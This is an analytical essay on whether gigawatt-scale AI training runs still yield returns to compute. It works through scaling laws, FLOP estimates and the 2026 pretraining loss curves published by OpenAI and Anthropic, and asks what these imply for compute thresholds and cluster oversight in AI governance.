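# How the outcome of gigawatt-scale training runs should change compute governance and safety planning

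## What do gigawatt-scale training runs test?

A gigawatt-scale training run trains a single AI model on a cluster of chips that draws about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly what the largest aluminium smelters use. AI companies are now training on clusters of about this size. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the cluster for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, needed 27 megawatts. A gigawatt is about 37 times as much.

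These runs matter outside the companies because much AI policy assumes that models trained with more computation are more capable, a pattern researchers found in much smaller runs. Some laws impose duties once a model's training computation passes a set amount, and proposals to monitor large data centres assume that training the most capable models requires them. Nobody could be sure in advance that the pattern would continue at a gigawatt, and if it does not, rules based on it may apply to the wrong models.

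### Where the computation goes

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts. This work is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this amount of work from FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers quote.

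In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text and code. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gives the usual rule of thumb for the compute required, which is 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took about 4×10^25 FLOP to train, so by this rule it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens.

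Post-training turns the pretrained model into a useful one. It consists mainly of fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a big model. They also wrote that improvements made after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. By 2025, however, the cost of post-training was approaching that of pretraining, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

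Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. It doesn't count as training compute, and it can be large because current models often reason at length before they answer.

The capability a developer gets from a given number of FLOP also depends on its training methods. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. For example, *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-AI company Magic, reports matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about 50 times fewer FLOP. Researchers combine hardware and method in one measure, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A run of 10^26 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as the base year's has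 an effective compute of 4×10^26 FLOP.

### The scaling law

Pretraining loss is a pretrained model's average error in predicting text or code that it did not see in training. It is calculated by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over all tokens. A loss of 2.0, in natural logarithms, means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5%. Even a perfect model could not reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable.

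A scaling law relates loss to compute:

L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and A and a are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of real runs. E is usually called the irreducible loss and the second term the reducible loss, names that come from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020).

Returns to compute diminish steeply even when the scaling law holds perfectly. If the exponent a is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(-0.05), a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts 11% of what is left, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by slightly less. Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times the compute.

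Kaplan and colleagues obtained the value 0.05 from a fit that left out the floor, E, so their 11% is a reduction in the whole loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the floor can understate scaling exponents by more than a factor of two. It refits data from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide compute between model size and data, and finds a compute exponent between 0.16 and 0.18 when the floor is included. With those exponents, ten times the compute removes 31 to 34% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes only 50 to 75 times the compute.

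Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 and the floor is 1.8, close to the floor in that refit. After a tenfold increase in compute, the formula with a floor gives a loss of 1.98 if the exponent is 0.05, and 1.93 to 1.94 if it is 0.16 to 0.18. The formula without a floor gives 1.78 with an exponent of 0.05, which is below the 1.8 floor. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret without its formula, and a forecast for a gigawatt run depends a lot on how precisely the small runs determine the floor, E.

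Developers do make such forecasts. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a scaling law with a floor on loss to runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the large run began, without looking at partial results, and the prediction was very close. A gigawatt-scale test would naturally follow the same procedure, with developers fitting the law on small runs, recording a prediction, training the large model, and comparing the result with the prediction.

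Accurate loss forecasts do not yet give accurate capability forecasts. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks. Most of those predictions were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems, and OpenAI added that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. One successful forecast at GPT-4's size also does not guarantee that the next will succeed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, cautions that the slope of a scaling law can differ between regimes, so the law is a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

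### From a gigawatt to FLOP

How far beyond GPT-4 does a gigawatt go? The conversion takes four steps.

1. Chips: divide the power by the power per chip. At 2 kilowatts each, a gigawatt runs 500,000 chips.
2. Peak speed: at 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the cluster could in theory do 1.25×10^21 FLOP per second.
3. Utilisation: chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 35% of peak, the cluster does about 4.4×10^20 FLOP per second.
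4. Time: 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives 3.4×10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took around 2×10^25 FLOP to train, so this is about 170 times as much. It is also far above the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds that lawmakers have set.

The chip figures are for Nvidia's Blackwell generation and are mostly accurate. iFactory's *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide*, a vendor's page, lists a rack of 72 chips at about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip. It lists the rack's speed at 16-bit precision as 360×10^15 FLOP per second, or 5×10^15 per chip. This is twice the figure above, probably because chip makers often quote a speed that applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros and the chip can skip them. Ordinary pretraining doesn't benefit from this, so it is safer to assume half the quoted speed.

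The power figure of two kilowatts per chip is the weaker point. By Epoch AI's overhead factors, networking and other equipment outside the servers adds 14%, bringing power per chip to 1.9 kilowatts. Cooling and power conversion add about 40% more at peak, bringing it to 2.7 kilowatts. Two kilowatts is about right if "a gigawatt" means the power that reaches the computing equipment, but too low if it means the site's total draw. It is not always clear from announcements which is meant.

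Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At peak speed, the chips would have done 10^26 FLOP in that time. The run took 4×10^25, so utilisation was 40%. A figure of 35% for a cluster with thirty times as many chips seems reasonable, if a little cautious.

| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Base case, as above | 3.4×10^27 |
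| The gigawatt includes cooling and power conversion | 2.5×10^27 |
| The run gets half the cluster | 1.7×10^27 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, at twice the speed | 6.8×10^27 |
| The run lasts nine months | 1.0×10^28 |

An estimate based on actual sites gives about the same figure. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in 90 to 100 days, and expected xAI's Colossus 2 site to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026. Doubling 70 runs of 2×10^25 FLOP each gives 2.8×10^27 FLOP.

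These figures describe what a cluster could do, but a company with a gigawatt site does not have to use it all to train one model. It also needs compute to serve customers and run experiments. Transformer cites one estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference alone. Training compute may also be split between pretraining and post-training, and only pretraining tests the scaling law.

### Two meanings of "returns fade"

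Returns hold if more pretraining compute keeps producing gains in line with past ones, and fade if the gains are clearly smaller. People use "returns fade" to describe two quite different events.

The first is a break in the scaling law, in which a large run's loss is higher than the loss extrapolated from small runs. A flattening curve is not enough to establish a break, because the law itself flattens as loss approaches its floor, E. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) makes this point about the straight lines that researchers often draw through such data. A break can be identified only by comparing the measured loss with a prediction.

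Even if a run clearly missed the loss predicted by the scaling law, the cause would be uncertain. The law assumes that the developer tunes the run properly and has enough data. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish when either model size or data stays fixed while the other grows, so a company that ran short of good text would see its loss drift above the predicted curve, much as it would if scaling had reached a more fundamental limit. Outsiders would have trouble detecting the miss or its cause. OpenAI, for example, published its GPT-4 curve on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1, and measured the loss on a private codebase.

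The other event is economic: loss follows the scaling law exactly, but the same chips would be more valuable in other uses. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the choice to the publication Transformer as a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. The standard example is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Pretraining compute had grown roughly 100-fold with each earlier GPT model, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less than it had for GPT-4.5, the previous model. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of the company's chips for three months, while training models to reason was giving comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost.

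This episode is consistent with the scaling law still holding, though many commentators took it as proof that scaling had ended. An economic fade can reverse, because large pretraining runs become attractive again if chips become plentiful or the easy gains from post-training run out. A fade can also happen at one company and not at another, since it depends on what else each could do with its chips.

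### The argument for compute rules, and its mirror image

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Cluster oversight means monitoring or controlling the chips and data centres that run large AI workloads.

1. A model's capability tracks its training compute.
2. Training runs large enough to produce the most capable models are few and visible.
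3. So rules on training compute, together with cluster oversight, reach the most capable models.

Premise 1 claims both that more compute lowers loss, which is the scaling law, and that lower loss brings more capability. Heim and Koessler rely on both claims, and add that more capable models tend to pose greater risks, through misuse and because more people come to depend on them. For premise 2, they note that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and that a cloud provider can verify it without learning trade secrets. The data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes tracking 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States through satellite images and permit records. Heim and Koessler's version of the conclusion is fairly modest. They would use thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer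 examination, and base most safety measures on tests of the models themselves.

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Proposals to do this by capping compute depend on the same premises.

The matching argument starts from the opposite result.

4. If returns fade, further capability comes mainly from better algorithms, better data, post-training and inference compute.
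5. Counts of training compute register these gains poorly, and the work behind them needs no conspicuous cluster.
6. So compute thresholds and cluster oversight miss a growing share of the most capable models, and regulators should turn to other measures, such as direct tests of capability.

Heim and Koessler accept part of this, writing that other metrics become more relevant to the extent that scaling laws cease to hold. There is also evidence that methods other than scale can produce a lot of progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better model recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about three billionths of what a gigawatt cluster can do in 90 days. Gains of this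 kind arrive whether or not returns to scale fade. Premise 4 is the further claim that they would become the main source of progress.

Together, the two arguments amount to an update rule, which states in advance how each result should change beliefs or policy. The rule is to keep relying on compute if returns hold and to move away from it if they fade. It does not specify which kind of fading should trigger the change. If the scaling law breaks, a bigger pretraining run would perform worse than predicted. If returns fade for economic reasons, the run would still work as predicted, and a developer with spare chips could go back to larger runs at any time.

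## What have the runs of 2026 shown so far?

OpenAI and Anthropic both published pretraining losses in late 2026. Loss was still falling at both companies, and at OpenAI it fell much faster than before. This is good evidence against a plateau in pretraining but weaker evidence about returns to compute, because neither company published the FLOP used to reach each loss, and most of the compute figures that have come out are far below what a gigawatt cluster could do.

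### Clusters and known runs

In late 2025 Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach about a gigawatt during 2026: Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly forecast that single-company gigawatt campuses such as Abilene would be complete in 2026. A gigawatt run was probably possible by late 2026, but we can't tell from these construction forecasts who has done one.

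The largest run with a public estimate is much smaller. According to Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary, it is Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025 and which used about 5×10^26 FLOP. This is 25 times GPT-4's compute, but the base-case gigawatt cluster described earlier could do it in 13 days. Only the pretraining portion tests the scaling law. According to the same LessWrong discussion, Grok 4's reinforcement learning used nearly as much compute as its pretraining. If so, the pretraining took perhaps 2.5×10^26 to 3×10^26 FLOP.

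The newest figures are lower still. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some far less. The models below that threshold include some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure covers both pretraining and post-training. A gigawatt cluster would perform 10^26 FLOP in under three days.

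| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of a 90-day gigawatt run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4×10^25 | 1.2% |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | below 3% |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 15% |
| Gigawatt cluster, base case | 3.4×10^27 | 100% |

McCandlish's "most" leaves room for exceptions, which may be the models that matter here. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is consistent with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest model lines, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. Nesov guessed that the models below 10^26 include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. Developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes, so any of the leading companies could have done a much larger run without outsiders learning its size.

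### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base (pretrained) models, starting with GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers adopt loss as a shared measure and pace their work by common limits on it.

OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out text from its own codebase. Staff had long favoured this test. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes them calling the codebase their best held-out data because they know it is not on the public internet, so no model can have memorised it.

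overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values from Pachocki's post. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the values for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
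| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began producing major new mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that loss hardly changed in the middle of the series, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was an exception, and OpenAI didn't match its loss until GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz sees improvement starting with GPT-5.3, and loss had fallen well below 0.8 by GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model. An internal model from November has an even lower loss.

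In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted one straight line to the series before February 2026 and another after it. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

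The break is clear, but the factor of seven is rather fragile. The fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and a break date from at most 13 models, only a few of which came out after February 2026. Cotra and Denain left the November internal model out of the fit. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give speed-ups of 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work.

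The ratio also depends heavily on the baseline. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out only months apart, then reached a long plateau before falling quickly again. Two straight lines cannot represent those three phases. Over the little under four years from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year. The pace since February is between two and three times that average. This is still a clear acceleration, but it looks more like a return to progress after a stall than a sevenfold departure from a long-run trend.

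### Is the break an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. This could happen in several ways, and they wouldn't all skew the curve in the same direction.

OpenAI's loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, because it is an average per token. If a new tokenizer covers the same code with 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before spreads the same total error over fewer tokens, and a loss of 0.91 becomes 0.96. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o in 2024, moving from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens to one of about 200,000, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for this.

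If so, the error would hide some of the real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the plateau look flatter than it was and inflating METR's ratio. It would not explain the 2026 drop without a second change of tokenizer, this time to shorter tokens. Magic avoids the problem in its own comparisons by measuring loss per byte of text, and OpenAI could presumably do the same.

The choice of test data is a more serious worry. Ord objected that developers now train their models on more code, and since the test set is code, loss could fall more on this test than on text in general. Patel and Han had the same problem when they compared training datasets from different years. They decided that loss on a fixed dataset could not fairly compare models with different training data, so they used scores on simple benchmarks instead.

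In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, correcting for tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, meaning that a model that is good at predicting code is usually good at predicting other text as well. Ivanov concluded that the focus on code probably doesn't matter much.

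But the 19 models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, so one would expect the large models to beat the small ones on every kind of text. The correlation therefore does little to show whether a single company lowered its loss on code by changing its data mix. Magic's figures for its compute savings vary with the test text. Its recipe needs 48 times less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro to reach the same loss on private code and 45 times less on research papers, but 127 times less on mathematical reasoning.

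OpenAI also admits that it had little held-out data, but this is probably the least serious of the three problems for the trend. Every model was tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all the losses together and mostly cancels out in comparisons between models.

*Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts that the shape is an artefact, and the drop itself does seem real. The size of the speed-up is less certain, because an uncorrected tokenizer and a growing share of code would both exaggerate it.

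### Larger runs or better methods?

Suppose the drop is real. It could come from larger runs, from more efficient ones, or from both, and a plot of loss against date cannot tell these apart. The reason is easiest to see by adding algorithmic efficiency to the scaling law:

L = E + A·(C·g)^(-a)

Here g is the gain in algorithmic efficiency, and loss depends only on the product C·g, the effective compute. A company that uses ten times last year's compute with last year's methods gets the same loss as one that uses last year's compute with methods ten times as efficient, and both would be the same point on OpenAI's chart. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the chart as evidence of continued progress and asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

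Magic published a plot of that kind for its own models. It trained models at several scales with one recipe, drew a curve of their loss against compute, and marked competitors' models on the same axes. The plot shows two things that OpenAI's chart doesn't. Movement along the curve shows what more compute does when the methods stay fixed, and the horizontal distance from the curve to a competitor's model shows the difference in efficiency.

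Without such a plot, the argument has to rest on circumstantial evidence. The most detailed case for larger runs is in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post that criticises METR for omitting it. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its stock of chips kept growing. A model with the internal name Spud followed in about March 2026, close to METR's break date. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With its pretraining problems solved, OpenAI could scale up several times in quick succession, using chips it already had. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra are five to six months apart, and outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, so the timing is consistent with this account.

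gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat and does not claim that it is certainly true. It fits the long plateau well. It also implies that part of the acceleration is temporary, because a company can only use up a backlog once. It is not purely a story about compute, however, since two years of accumulated research would improve efficiency too.

A rough calculation suggests that more compute alone was not enough to reach a loss of 0.76. If a whole GPT number means about 100 times more compute, half a number should mean about ten times more. By that convention, a tenfold increase lowered loss by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and by 0.034 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Reaching 0.76 from GPT-4.5 requires a further drop of 0.116, which would take about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute at the first rate and about 2,600 times at the second. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, a gigawatt cluster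 running for 90 days provides about 17 times GPT-4.5's compute, which is less than either estimate.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, because they depend on several assumptions. Both rates include whatever efficiency OpenAI gained between those models, so compute alone would have done less. But the second rate is too low if GPT-4.5 was a disappointing run or if the tokenizer change hid some of its progress. Even at the favourable rate, the fall would require more compute than a 90-day gigawatt run provides, and I expect returns have diminished since GPT-4. Better methods, or training data closer to the test set, probably explain much of the fall.

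In the post, as quoted by overfeed.news, Pachocki suggests that 2027 could bring a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements". That also sounds more like a description of research results than of bigger clusters.

The effects of better methods and larger scale also can't be fully separated, even in principle, because some methods help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this by supposing that mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4-fold in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A company that adopts the method and scales up at the same time gets the 4-fold gain. Most of that gain depends on the method and the scale together, so there is no correct way to divide it between them.

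Patel and Han go further and suggest that model research has mainly helped by making large amounts of compute usable at all. Large runs can become unstable, exceed the available memory or become very slow, and much research consists of solving these problems. If OpenAI's long stall ended because researchers solved such a problem, then the fix was algorithmic, but the gain came from the compute it made usable.

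Google DeepMind is the only leading developer to have publicly credited compute for a particular result. According to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. In the company's view, then, more compute still improves capability at Google. But its explanation covers the finished model, so it doesn't show whether the extra compute helped in pretraining, post-training or both.

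### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's data provide a partial check on whether OpenAI's break was mainly a recovery. If it was, a company with a different history should show a different curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's pretraining losses on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

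Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the curve's release, highlights the November model. Its loss is far lower than its predecessors', and it scores clearly higher on Anthropic's capability measure than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Anthropic measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so, as Faisal reports, one can compare the shape of its curve with OpenAI's but not the height.

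According to METR, as summarised by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less distinct than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This is roughly what gw's account predicts, since a company that never stalled has less catching up to do and its curve therefore bends less.

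Anthropic's milder bend appeared on different test data, so a flaw peculiar to OpenAI's codebase or tokenizer cannot explain it, although a general shift towards training on code might have affected both companies. The milder bend also suggests that recovery from a stall does not fully explain the 2026 results. Something else may have helped both companies that year, but the curves don't show whether it was new chips, better methods or AI assistance with research.

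The evidence about compute is more direct for Anthropic. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, but said compute remains an important foundation for AI development. Training compute figures for most of the company's models support his claim about algorithms. A 2026 Claude model trained on less than 10^26 FLOP used at most 2.5 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B did in 2024, yet current models can do far more than Llama could. Post-training accounts for part of that difference, and better pretraining accounts for the rest.

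The evidence is weakest for the most capable models. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, made an unusually large jump in capability. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI, but it withheld the details because it considers them sensitive. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* accepts this explanation but says Anthropic probably increased training compute as well, and cites similar speculation about pretraining by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If Nesov is right about which models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, then Anthropic has not disclosed the compute used for its most capable models, which would be the most informative about returns to scale.

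### Why capability scores show no matching break

Progress on tests of finished models has not sped up so far, as it should after a sharp fall in loss if lower loss brings more capability. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in the trend in early 2026 on either the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, or METR's own capability index.

Capability progress did speed up, but earlier, while OpenAI's loss was still on its plateau. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew about 90% faster. It also cites a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task models can complete. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, beginning around the time developers introduced reasoning models and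 expanded reinforcement learning. When the loss later began to fall quickly, capability progress did not speed up further.

METR offered an explanation on 5 December in a research note by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores even if loss hardly changes. Models can use output tokens fairly freely in both indices, so the scores reflect both kinds of progress. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from better use of tokens before 2026 and more from pretraining since then, the indices could rise steadily even though the source of the gains changed. Kaplan's article supports the first half of this explanation, reporting that large-scale reinforcement learning brought large gains in capability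 with almost no change in loss.

METR presents this as one possible explanation, in a type of publication that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports. One of Epoch AI's results loosely fits this explanation. The fourth measure in its comparison showed no acceleration. That measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted settings.

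The indices may also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the results by developer and finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models led the field at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. On this reading, each company sped up once, perhaps when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, and the index followed whichever company was ahead. A break in OpenAI's pretraining might therefore not appear in an index of the best model from any company, particularly if a competitor is ahead.

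METR's explanation should be testable on benchmarks that strictly limit output tokens, where a model has to rely mainly on what it learned in pretraining. If the explanation is right, OpenAI's 2026 models should show a break from the earlier trend on those benchmarks. If scores there also rise at the old rate, the recent fall in loss on OpenAI's codebase has brought less capability than the size of the fall suggests.

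## Does AI progress need large amounts of compute if pretraining fades?

AI progress would probably still need large amounts of compute, but for different work. If larger pretraining runs stopped yielding worthwhile gains, developers could still improve their models through reinforcement learning and better algorithms. But reinforcement learning now uses a lot of compute, and so does the research that produces better algorithms. The main effect would be to weaken the link between a model's capability and the size of its final training run, which was already loose before 2026.

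### Capability at constant loss

Anthropic rates models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In his December article, Kaplan compared these ratings with pretraining losses from OpenAI and Anthropic. Losses can only be compared between models from the same company. 机器之心 reports the main figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
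| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. On the public version of the index, where o1 and o3 have scores similar to those used here, Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, and that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in about a year, but at 6 points a year, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

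GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. It scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining probably helped too, though some of that gain may come from newer post-training.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cautions that the scores come from different evaluation settings. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. This makes comparing Claude scores with GPT scores risky, but it matters much less for comparisons within one company.

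More importantly, the index does not separate gains from training from gains from compute used to answer questions. o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer, so they use more inference compute per question than GPT-4o, and some of the 22 points come from that. The figures show that capability can rise a lot while loss stays the same, but not that it can rise without more compute.

### Why reinforcement learning was cheap

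Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller run to the state of post-training at the time. Most developers had been spending about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the techniques behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

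Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new techniques could match its overall performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

Tripling post-training compute adds little to total training compute only while post-training is small relative to pretraining. If post-training compute is s times pretraining compute, tripling it multiplies the total by (1 + 3s)/(1 + s).

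| Post-training compute relative to pretraining | Increase in total training compute from tripling post-training |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| Equal | 100% |
| 10 times as much | 182% |

Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Grok 4 was already close to the third row of the table, since its reinforcement learning reportedly used nearly as much compute as its pretraining.

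Time was a constraint as well as compute. OpenAI could have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long and used too much compute for experiments. Larger models take more compute to run in the simulated tasks that reinforcement learning depends on. Good tasks also take time to build, so a company that is short of them can't fix the problem simply by adding chips.

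Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into the model's own attempts. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to write each token of an attempt, and training on that token takes about 6 more if the developer uses the attempt for training. An attempt that runs ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much compute, even if it still earns only one score at the end. Training models for day-long tasks therefore takes much more compute per score than training them on short mathematics problems.

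FLOP counts also understate how many chips reinforcement learning occupies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining runs at 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5 to 20% in their main description and 1 to 10% in the appendix. At the middle of each range, a FLOP of reinforcement learning occupies a chip two to seven times as long as a FLOP of pretraining. A shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning could therefore lower a developer's FLOP count without changing its demand for chips.

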